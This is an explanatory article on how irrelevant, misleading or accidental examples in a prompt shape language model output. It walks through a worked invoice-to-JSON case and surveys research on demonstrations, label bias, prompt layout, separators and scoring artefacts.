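# How Stray Examples in a Prompt Cause Formatting Errors in Language Model Output

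## What is a spurious example, and what counts as a formatting error caused by one?

People often show a large language model, a program that continues text, what they want by putting a few worked examples in the input. Models are good at picking up the intended pattern, but they also pick up unintended details, such as an example's date format, a field it happened to contain, or a row of dashes at its end. A spurious example is one that is unrelated to the present request or misleading about the output wanted. The resulting formatting errors matter most when a second program reads the output. That program is written for one date format and a fixed set of fields, and it will either reject anything else or, worse, accept it and misread it.

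### How a model chooses the next token

Models read and write tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, then adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of such systems, treats the prompt as the fixed first tokens of the sequence, and every later prediction is conditional on them. The response is essentially complete when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token.

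A small change in the logits can change the format of the output. Suppose a model is about to write a date and only two tokens are likely: "2026", with a logit of 4, and "14", with a logit of 3. Softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Adding 2 to the second logit swaps the percentages. The first token then determines the format of the whole date, because a date that begins with the day cannot become year-first partway through.

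In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a single random token, such as "Promotion", in front of an unrelated question. This raised the token's logit in all five models they tested. The distracting tokens usually started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001. A distracting context could multiply those probabilities by 10 to 100, which still leaves most of the tokens unlikely. In a date, the probabilities of a slash and a hyphen may start much closer together, so the same increase in logit could change which one the model outputs.

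Nearly all of these models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then moves information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. The rest of the layer processes each position separately, so an example can affect the output only through attention. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 96 layers with 96 heads in each.

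### One stream of text

The context is everything the model receives before it writes: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, documents, and results from tools such as a search engine. A chat window shows these in separate boxes, but the model receives them as what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls "a single flat token sequence", with special tokens marking where each message starts and whose it is.

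OpenAI's (2025) format for its gpt-oss models has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A question about the weather, the model's call to a weather function, the data it returns and the start of the reply are all in one string. According to *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for people who run open models, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it if the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing.

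Where an example sits in the prompt can matter as much as its content. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with and without two solved questions as examples. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, got about 88% right with no examples. With the two examples pasted inline, it got between 75% and 78% under three wordings of the prompt and 37% under a fourth. When the same examples were laid out as earlier chat turns, it got just under 90% under all four wordings. Two even smaller models showed the same pattern, while Falcon3-3B's accuracy hardly changed. These figures measure correct answers rather than correct formatting, but the examples' content was the same in both layouts, so it cannot explain the loss by itself.

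### In-context learning

Before GPT-3, fitting a model to a task usually meant training it further on thousands of labelled samples. Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could often adapt to a task from the context alone, with no change to its weights, the numbers fixed in training. They called this in-context learning and credited earlier work on GPT-2 with attempting it. A demonstration is a sample input with its output. Zero-shot prompting gives an instruction and no demonstrations, one-shot prompting gives one demonstration, and few-shot prompting gives a handful, which for GPT-3 was typically 10 to 100, as many as fitted into its context of 2,048 tokens.

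Brown and colleagues observed that content or format can be hard to convey without a demonstration. A request for a table of 200-metre world records, for example, leaves open what the table should look like. Demonstrations are still useful with later models. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to extract fields from synthetic Spanish electricity bills. One demonstration raised its F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed values, from 78% to 90%. But the same billing date can appear in those bills as "12 de enero de 2021", "12/01/2021" or "12.01.2021", so whoever writes a demonstration has to choose a style.

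### An invoice with a bad example

Suppose a company wants to turn invoices into records in JSON, a common notation for named fields and their values. Its prompt asks for exactly three fields, `invoice_number`, `date` and `total`, with the date in year-month-day order. Then comes a single demonstration, which somebody pasted in from an older system. It consists of the text of an invoice dated 3 February 2026, with a "Paid" stamp, and this record:

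```
{"invoice_number": "1874", "date": "03/02/2026",
 "total": 210.00, "status": "paid"}
```

The prompt ends with a new invoice: number 2291, dated 14 March 2026, for 96.50, with no word about payment. The company wants this:

```
{"invoice_number": "2291", "date": "2026-03-14",
 "total": 96.50}
```

A model that follows the demonstration too closely writes this:

```
{"invoice_number": "2291", "date": "14/03/2026",
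 "total": 96.50, "status": "paid"}
```

The number and the total are right, but the date is in the wrong format, and there is a fourth field that is not in the prompt's instructions and whose value has no basis in the new invoice. A strict program rejects the record, while a lenient one accepts it and marks an unpaid bill as paid. If the lenient program reads dates month first, it may also swap the day and month on the next invoice when that invoice is dated in the first twelve days of a month.

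### Irrelevant, misleading and accidental examples

An *irrelevant* example belongs to another task, such as a film review with the label "positive" left over in the invoice prompt. A *misleading* example belongs to the right task but shows the wrong output form, as the record with the slashes does. An *accidental* example is text that nobody meant as an example, such as an earlier reply in the same conversation or a record inside a document the model has to read. "Accidental" describes how the text got into the prompt, so an example can be both accidental and irrelevant, as an earlier reply about recipes would be if it sat above the invoice.

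An example is irrelevant because of the task it comes from, and whether it does harm has to be measured separately. Niu and colleagues take the question of which continent Greece is on and put four sentences beside it: Messi is a football player, Japan is in Asia, Greece is in Asia, and "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". None of them contains the right answer, but we would expect their effects to differ. Some irrelevant sentences even help. When asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian in Russia, it favoured Spanish.

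Demonstrations can teach a model the right format and still lead it to wrong answers. In several experiments in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), sixteen demonstrations taught a model to answer in one lower-case word, as the task required. In another, all sixteen came from a single question template, and the model applied that template's spatial shortcut to templates that reverse it. Accuracy fell from 7.35% to 3.75%.

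A model's own mistake can become an accidental example. Agent software, in which a model calls tools in a loop, usually adds a failed call and its error message to the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the effect on six small models. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

### Kinds of formatting anomaly

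A surface feature is a property of a text's form, such as punctuation, layout, length, field names or exact wording, as opposed to its meaning. A formatting anomaly is output whose form departs from the request, whether or not its content is right. In the invoice task the main kinds would look like this:

| Anomaly | Instance |
|---|---|
| Wrong schema or field name | `invoice_no` in place of `invoice_number` |
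| Leaked example content | "paid", or the old invoice number 1874, in the new record |
| Stray delimiters or markup | a row of dashes after the closing brace |
| Wrong length or language | a paragraph about the invoice, or field names in Spanish |
| Label outside the permitted set | "electricity" where only "utilities", "rent" and "other" are valid |
| Invented further question and answer | a made-up third invoice, followed by its record |
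| Malformed tool call | a call to `save_invoices` when the tool is `save_invoice` |

Most of these errors appear in published evaluations, though examples don't always cause them. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), models asked for a bare value returned a small JSON object with the key and the value. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a case of leaked content. A demonstration and a new maths question both mentioned the digits 1–8, and the model applied the demonstration's method, which used groups that "sum to around 18", to the new question, which was about divisibility by 22. The failed tool calls in Gumaan's experiments had faults such as a pluralised tool name or a missing argument. Once a failed call and its error message were in the context, the small models repeated the call token for token on 19% of items, compared with 0% before.

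How often current models make formatting errors depends heavily on how strict the check is. The basic measure is the parse rate, the share of outputs from which a program can extract an answer in the required format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) also required outputs to fit a schema, a formal list of fields and types. GPT-5.4 passed 99.3% of the time, but only about 80% of its values were correct. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) added length limits and character patterns, and rejected outputs with anything before or after the JSON. Failures ranged from 3.5% of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Verma's main prompt contained a schema but no demonstrations, so many formatting errors occur without a spurious example.

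### What "caused by" means

That background rate is why the word "caused" needs a definition. An example causes an anomaly if the anomaly appears when the example is in the context and disappears, or becomes much rarer, when a matched example that lacks the feature takes its place. As a difference in probabilities:

$$\Delta = P(\text{anomaly} \mid \text{example}) - P(\text{anomaly} \mid \text{matched example})$$

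The matched example for the slashes is the same old invoice in the same position with the same record, except that the date reads `2026-02-03`. The fourth field stays because it needs a separate comparison. If slashes appear in 60 of 100 new records with the original example and in 15 of 100 with the matched one, the original example accounts for 45 percentage points, and the other 15 need another explanation.

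Deleting the demonstration would be a poorer comparison because it removes both the slashes and the only sample of a finished record, so either loss could cause a change in the output. Gumaan applied the stricter standard in the tool-call experiments, keeping the system prompt, goal and earlier steps byte-for-byte identical across conditions and varying only how, or whether, the failed attempt appeared.

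### Why a resemblance is not enough

Output that looks copied from an example may have another source. In Verma's study, all 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts were wrapped in Markdown fences, the rows of backticks that mark a block of code, although the prompt asked for JSON only and showed no demonstration. If the prompt had contained a fenced example, the fences would have looked copied. The share of fenced attempts was lower under a variant with demonstrations, 25% against 49%, but the two sets of runs did not use matched questions, and Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt works better.

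Even when a model's output repeats the prompt exactly, the cause can be unclear. In the question-answering tests of *MultiLoKo* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 began most of their English answers with "answer is", which repeats the end of the prompt. *MultiLoKo* says the cause is probably overtraining on tasks in the style of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Changing the end of the prompt would help to show whether the models were copying it or had learned the phrase in training.

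The same doubt arises when a model adds a further question of its own. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a base model (one without chat training) that answered a test question and then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with their options and correct answers. None of these questions was in the input, so the content must have come from training, though the layout of the prompt may have encouraged the model to keep going.

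The opposite mistake is also possible. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a measure that treats matches of as few as five words with a published book as evidence of memorisation. A model asked to expand a plot summary can produce such a match by reusing words from the summary, but a 200-word match is very unlikely to arise that way.

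The word "paid" in the invoice record is a one-word match. It may come from the demonstration or from the many billing records in the training data with a similar field. Changing only that word in the demonstration to "overdue" would test this. If the new records then contain "overdue", the value came from the demonstration.

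## What does a model pick up from an example besides the task?

Changing "paid" to "overdue" in the invoice demonstration tests one word in one example. Researchers have run the same kind of test across whole benchmarks, corrupting one property of the demonstrations at a time and measuring how the output changes. Most of these experiments use classification, in which the model gives each input one of a few fixed labels, because wrong labels are easy to plant and detect.

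### Task, label set and format

Suppose the invoice company also wants a category for every bill, and its demonstrations use the labels "utilities", "rent" and "other". A model can use these to learn the task, which is deciding what category a bill belongs in. It can also learn the label set (which categories exist) and the format, such as writing the label alone and in lower case. If the next bill is for electricity, "rent" is a task error, "electricity" is a label outside the set, and "Category: Utilities." is the right answer in the wrong format.

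A strict scoring program marks all of these answers wrong. So when demonstrations raise a model's accuracy, the score alone doesn't show what the model learned from them.

### Random labels

Correct labels turned out to matter much less than people had assumed. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set, so that a glowing film review might have the label "negative". They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. With random labels, scores fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They then corrupted other properties of the demonstrations:

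| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the same set | 0 to 5 points lower for nearly all models |
| Unrelated sentences in place of the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups |
| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower when the model predicts the label from the input |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

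The last row concerns what Min and colleagues call format, which is the pairing of inputs with labels inside the prompt. Their experiments could not produce errors in the form of the output, because the software chose the most probable of the permitted labels and so could never return an answer such as "Category: Utilities."

One of the six models, MetaICL, was GPT-2 Large with extra training in learning from demonstrations. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suggest that this training encouraged the model to use simple properties of the examples, such as their format, and to ignore the pairing of inputs with labels, which is harder to use.

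A later paper, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), analysed the same kind of experiment more closely and found that models were sensitive to wrong labels in some settings. Min and colleagues had already seen a drop of nearly 14 points for one model, GPT-J, on a financial dataset. A harsher test is to flip every label, so that all the good reviews are labelled "negative" and all the bad ones "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models kept answering from what they had learned in training despite the flipped labels, while large models could follow the flipped pattern. Consistently wrong examples may therefore mislead a larger model more easily.

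Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the context. Models could even learn new tasks from these labels, but they struggled to fully overcome preferences from training. Both findings are compatible with the small average losses from random labels reported in 2022, because random labels contradict one another and give the model no alternative rule to follow.

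### Answers copied from the examples

A model can also copy the answers themselves. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews with their labels and asked it to classify more. For one set of four reviews, changing nothing but their order moved accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They traced this instability to three biases:

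- **Majority-label bias:** the model favours the answer that appears most often in the examples.
- **Recency bias:** it favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative.
- **Common-token bias:** it favours words that were common in training. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

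The model also copied answers in tasks without fixed labels. When it completed factual statements such as "Obama was born in", 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from one of the four examples, though a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. The equivalent error in the invoice task would be copying the old invoice number into the new record.

To measure the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the test input with "N/A", which has no sentiment. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

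$$\text{score}_i = \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{N/A}}}$$

If a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", the scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, and the answer changes to "Negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. For longer answers, the correction applied only to the first token, because the rest hardly varied once the model had written that token.

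### How much of the benefit is formatting?

By 2024 researchers were mostly testing chat models, which write free text and can give a correct answer in an unusable form. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this to separate the three kinds of learning. They ran four models on nine classification datasets, with no examples and with five, and sorted the outputs into three groups: those outside the label set, those that named a permitted label in a form the scoring script did not recognise, and those that were valid.

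They then compared each question's output across the two conditions. If an output went from outside the label set to both valid and correct, they credited the gain to the label set, after subtracting changes in the opposite direction. They did the same for outputs in unrecognised forms, crediting those gains to format. The remaining gain was discrimination, the net change from wrong to right among outputs that were valid both times.

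Averaged over the datasets, the label set contributed 6.3 to 10.8 points of accuracy, depending on the model, and format contributed 1.6 to 5.5. Discrimination contributed only −1.8 to 0.9 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the examples changed 13% of the valid answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong.

The effect was largest on a dataset of questions that the model had to sort into six types, such as "location" or "numeric value". Without examples, only 9.4% of the outputs from Mistral 7B, a small open model, were valid. Five examples raised that share to 86% and accuracy from 6% to 65%.

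A more detailed instruction that listed the permitted labels often worked as well as the examples. These are the average shares of valid outputs:

| Model | Neither | Detailed instruction | Five examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.3% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 81.1% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.0% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 76.3% | 86.9% | 96.6% | 98.3% |

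The models learned what a valid output looks like nearly as well from examples with wrong labels as from correct ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, correct examples raised the share of valid outputs by 18.7 percentage points and incorrect ones by 18.3. An example with wrong content can therefore still determine the form of the output, whether or not that form is wanted.

### When the right label is missing

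Examples can also make a model break the required format. In another experiment, Long and colleagues chose the five examples for each question so that none of them had the correct label. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of valid outputs was 15 points lower than with no examples. The drop was 65 points on a set of tweets to be classed as "hate" or "non-hate".

Because there were only two labels, all five examples must have had the same wrong one. Long and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's uncertainty about which word to use for the right answer, since the examples never showed it. Something similar could happen in the invoice task if every example had the status "paid". For an unpaid bill, the model would have to choose its own word, and "unpaid", "due" and "outstanding" are all plausible. Even correct, relevant examples can cause formatting errors if together they show too little of the permitted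 range.

### Phrasing, length and layout

Long and colleagues also tested whether models copy the style of examples. They rewrote the sample summaries and short stories in the active voice, the passive voice or more formal language, keeping the meaning. They then scored the model's output by how much its wording overlapped with a human-written text. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's summaries of casual chat conversations scored 26.4 with no examples, 32.3 with the original examples and 27.6 with the formal ones, so the formal wording removed most of the benefit of giving examples. This is indirect evidence that the model copied the formality, because the score would also fall if the formal examples had made the summaries worse in some other way.

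Models can also pick up on a text's length. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, used seven two-label datasets. They chose eight of the longest inputs with one label and eight of the shortest with the other, so that length predicted the label within the prompt. Then they sorted the test inputs into six groups by length. A model that had learned this false rule would do well on long inputs with the label of the long examples and badly on short inputs with that label.

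All five models that Schoch and Ji tested, which had between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, showed this pattern. Llama 3 8B generally began to show it at around eight examples, and more examples typically strengthened it. On one dataset, an average length difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to produce it. Among versions of a single model from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently more or less biased. Schoch and Ji could also counter a length bias from earlier training by choosing examples with the opposite pattern.

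Their experiments measure how the length of the input affects the choice of label. Because the task is classification with one-word answers, the results cannot show whether long sample answers lead to long replies.

The layout of a prompt can affect a model's output even when some of the words make no sense. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying*, gave models four sample translations, two with words similar to the new sentence and two with similar grammar. They put a heading above each pair to explain why it was chosen. The headings improved the translations of two models with about 7 billion parameters, but in most cases so did headings with random nouns, such as "similar nobody". Removing one or both headings usually reduced the gain.

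On nine further benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and common sense, three small models did at least as well with the random headings as with an ordinary prompt in 25 of 27 comparisons when the examples included worked reasoning. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either prompt. The scores measure translation quality and the number of correct answers, so they show that layout affects performance, but not that a model reproduces the layout in its output.

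### Replacing examples with formatting instructions

If examples mainly show a chat model what its output should look like, a few words describing the output should work as well. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five models and 56 languages. Without examples, the chat models tended to explain their answers or add phrases such as "Sure! I can help you with that", which made automatic scoring difficult. Examples made these additions less common.

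The researchers then added instructions about the form of the answer. On two sets of questions about short passages, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better with these instructions and no examples than with the original prompt and four examples. Llama 2-Chat, a weaker model, benefited less and still needed examples in most languages.

The formatting instructions also made bad examples less harmful to the stronger models' scores. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the sample answers with answers to other questions, GPT-4's score on one of the two sets fell by 9.6 points with the original prompt but did not fall with the formatting instructions. GPT-3.5's loss shrank from 5.5 points to 2.3, while Llama 2-Chat's hardly changed.

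Base models were far more vulnerable. The same corrupted answers lowered XGLM's score by about 25 points and Llama 2's by about 27, though random labels in most of the classification tasks lowered their scores by around one point or less. Extracting fields from an invoice is more like answering questions about a passage than choosing between two labels, so the small effects found in 2022 are a poor guide to it. In a passage task, a sample answer shows where to look as well as what to write, and a random answer from elsewhere removes that information.

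### Better format, poor answers

In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, learning the format did little for the accuracy of Gemma 3 1B, a model with one billion parameters. The questions were about compass directions, such as the direction of a lake from someone walking along its shore. Random guessing among the eight directions would get 12.5% right. With no examples, the model got 4.4% right, and 72% of its wrong answers repeated a direction from the question. Sixteen examples raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only to 11.4%.

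In the run that roughly halved accuracy, all sixteen examples were about lakes. The study attributes the drop to the model applying the lake rule to islands, where the water is on the opposite side. Other results in the study suggest that this explains at most part of the drop. After further training on lake questions alone, the same model scored 58.7% on the same test, because the lake rule also works for three of the five other question types. If the sixteen examples had taught the model the lake rule, it should have scored about as well with them in the prompt.

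Accuracy also fell in two runs that used examples from all the question types, in one case from 7.40% to 2.60%. The examples seem to have taught the model what an answer looks like but very little about how to work one out.

Adding more examples changed how the model guessed. With 400 lake examples, 50 for each direction, it answered "south" to 3,380 of 4,800 questions. Because the examples were balanced, majority-label bias cannot explain this preference.

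### Do stronger models ignore examples?

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that stronger models take little from worked examples in mathematics. The study mainly tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, on school and competition problems. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box, using mathematical markup.

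Cheng and colleagues first found a fault in the usual scoring software. It took the last number in a reply as the answer, so it marked some correct boxed answers wrong. Under this scoring, examples appeared to help. When the researchers changed the software to read the boxed number, the models did best without any examples.

The faulty scoring is useful evidence about format. Cheng and colleagues used it while blanking out the questions in the examples, then the worked answers as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is ...". Scores fell at each step, but they stayed above the level without examples until the closing phrase was removed too. The phrase evidently showed the models how to present an answer.

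With the corrected scoring, the researchers damaged the examples in other ways, replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most cases, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters did not fall significantly. Some weaker or older models, such as Llama 2 7B, gained accuracy from intact examples. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore worked examples and rely on the instruction.

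That conclusion applies to reasoning. The experiment with damaged examples provides little evidence about format, because the instruction already specified a box and the corrected software read only what was in it. A reply could have copied the examples' length or closing phrase and still received the same score.

Even when reasoning, models probably don't ignore the examples entirely. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on the school problems with no examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the errors were on the same problems. The model always chose its most probable token, so the examples, not random sampling, changed which problems it got wrong.

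## How much do irrelevant examples and meaningless layout change the output?

Cheng and colleagues got opposite results on whether worked examples help, depending on how their software read the answers. The same problem affects studies of layout and irrelevant text. Most of them report only the share of answers that the scoring software accepts as correct, so a model can lose points by being wrong or by writing a right answer in the wrong form.

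### What a strict score measures

On a strict test, an answer counts only if the software can find it in the output and it is correct. The score is therefore a product:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{parse rate} \times \text{accuracy among parsed answers}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, the software can read 80 of the answers, and 72 of those are right. The parse rate is 80%, the accuracy among parsed answers is 90%, and the overall accuracy is 72%. A second model could score the same 72% with 96 readable answers, of which 75% are right. Perfect formatting could add up to 20 points to the first model's score, but at most 4 to the second's.

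The 20 unreadable answers may all be right or all be wrong, so the model's true accuracy could be anything from 72% to 92%. Somebody has to read them to find out. The 90% accuracy on the readable answers may also overstate the model's knowledge, because the model may keep to the format more often on easy questions.

If a new layout halves the parse rate to 40% and changes nothing else, the score drops from 72% to 36%, even though the model's underlying ability hasn't changed.

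### Searching for the best and worst layout

An often-cited figure on layout, a difference of 76 percentage points, comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). They described layouts with a small grammar. In "Passage: ... || Answer: ...", a colon and a space follow each field name, and two vertical bars separate the fields. The grammar can swap the colon for a dash, put the field names in capitals, or number the answer options I and II instead of A and B, all without changing the wording. The demonstrations and the new question share one layout, and the choice and order of the demonstrations stay the same.

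Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs of the model. The researchers therefore used a search method called Thompson sampling:

1. Each layout starts with a probability distribution for its accuracy, normally centred on the accuracy of the task's original layout.
2. The program draws a random value from every distribution and picks the layout with the highest draw.
3. It tests that layout on a small batch of questions and updates the distribution with the result.
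4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until half the budget is gone. Then it looks for the worst layout in the same way, picking the lowest draw each time.

Suppose the original layout gets 60% of the questions right. Every layout then starts with the distribution Beta(7.5, 5), whose mean is 7.5/12.5 = 0.6. If a layout gets 8 of its first 20 questions right, the program adds the 8 successes to the first number and the 12 failures to the second, which gives Beta(15.5, 17). The mean drops to 0.48, so the program is less likely to pick that layout again while looking for the best one. With a budget of 51,200 tested questions, the search estimated the difference between the best and worst accuracy to within one point of the true value.

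The median spread across 53 classification tasks was 7.5 points, with only ten random layouts tried for each task. The 76-point spread, on LLaMA-2-13B, was an extreme case. A search through 320 layouts found a median spread of 17 points and a maximum of 88 for the larger LLaMA-2-70B, and a median of 6 and a maximum of 56 for GPT-3.5. All of these models are now old. No single layout suited them all. A layout that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

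Most of these scores don't depend on parsing. For the open models, the software ranked the permitted answers by the probability the model gave them, as in Min and colleagues' random-label experiments, so every answer was valid. Exact matching, in which the model's text has to begin with the right answer, raised the median spread to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Changing one element of a layout, such as a separator, moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases with ranking and 24% with matching.

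Sclar and colleagues also counted how often the output matched any permitted answer, right or wrong. Across layouts, this share rose and fell with accuracy, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.96 depending on the model. Much of the extra spread under exact matching therefore probably came from outputs that were not valid answers.

Which layout is better can depend on which of the two scoring methods is used. In one task, the model has to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains. With ranking, accuracy was 4% when the field names ended in colons and 83% when they did not. With exact matching, the model wrote the right label 61% of the time with colons and 33% without. Random guessing would get 25%, well above 4%, so the colons must have pushed the ranking towards particular wrong labels.

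### Prompts in Markdown, JSON and YAML

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested larger changes by giving versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML (a notation that marks structure by indentation). On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. GPT-4 Turbo did better with Markdown, scoring 81.2% compared with 73.9% for JSON.

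GPT-4 Turbo had the smaller spread in five of seven comparisons, and He and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. But the largest difference in the study came from another version of GPT-4. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 76% with plain-text prompts and 22% with JSON prompts. The JSON prompt may have led the model to wrap its code in JSON too, which the test could not run. The study does not report a parse rate that could be used to check this explanation.

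The researchers also measured how often a model gave identical answers under two layouts. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, Markdown and JSON prompts produced the same answer only 16% of the time, even with random sampling turned off. That seems too low to reflect only which option the model chose. With accuracies of 60% and 50%, the model would choose the right option under both layouts on about 30% of questions even if its results under the two were unrelated. The same option written in two ways probably counted as two different answers.

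### One character between examples

The smallest change of all is in Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. They kept the demonstrations and the question and replaced only the character that separated one demonstration from the next, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols, including the line break. These are the best and worst accuracies on MMLU:

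| Model | Best | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 |

GPT-4o has the largest spread, but it averaged 69.3% over all 30 characters. It was fairly stable with most of them and very bad with the question mark, which alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so it can't distinguish this pattern from a model that varies with every character.

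The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the spread was 1.8 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 2.6 for Llama 3.1 70B. On a set of common-sense questions, the spread was 40 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 29 for the smaller Llama.

The separator between examples seems to matter a great deal when the model can learn the labels only from those examples. Su and colleagues replaced the meaningful category names for a set of bank customers' questions with codes such as "class_00". Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. Spaces also appear between ordinary words, so they give the model little help in finding where one example ends.

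All the demonstrations were in a single user message. *Measured or Real?* found that small models did worse with this arrangement than with separate chat turns, so the arrangement may cause part of the sensitivity to separators.

### Is the spread an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring methods. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 2025, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. The templates for multiple-choice questions varied the wording, the option labels and the requested form of the answer. The researchers scored the replies with the usual automatic methods and again with a second language model, which was given the question and the correct answer and judged whether the reply matched.

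The usual method for multiple choice was to rank the options by probability, as Sclar and colleagues had done. This avoids parse failures but can introduce other errors. For example, one template tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, so the probability of a bare "B" at the start of the reply is a poor guide to which option the model would write.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under ranking ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but twelve scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points, so 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The order of the four open models was also more stable with the judge. The average correlation between the models' orders under different templates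 rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the order never changed.

A judge isn't always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark, the researchers used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were about as consistent as with the judge (0.959 against 0.965). They also changed the demonstrations from template to template, so this is evidence that changing ordinary examples need not alter a model's overall rank.

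Two older models gave similar results. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the deviation fell from 14 points to 2, while average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. The usual scoring had evidently missed many of the model's right answers.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

The judge's averages hide many changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Gemma 2 was either right under every template or wrong under every template on only 52% of the questions checked. For GPT-4.1 mini on mathematics, the share was 68%. The models always chose their most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

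The average stays level because gains on some questions offset losses on others, much as they did when Long and colleagues added examples. These changes make little difference to a leaderboard, but for the invoice company, the model could get a particular bill right with one wording of the prompt and wrong with another.

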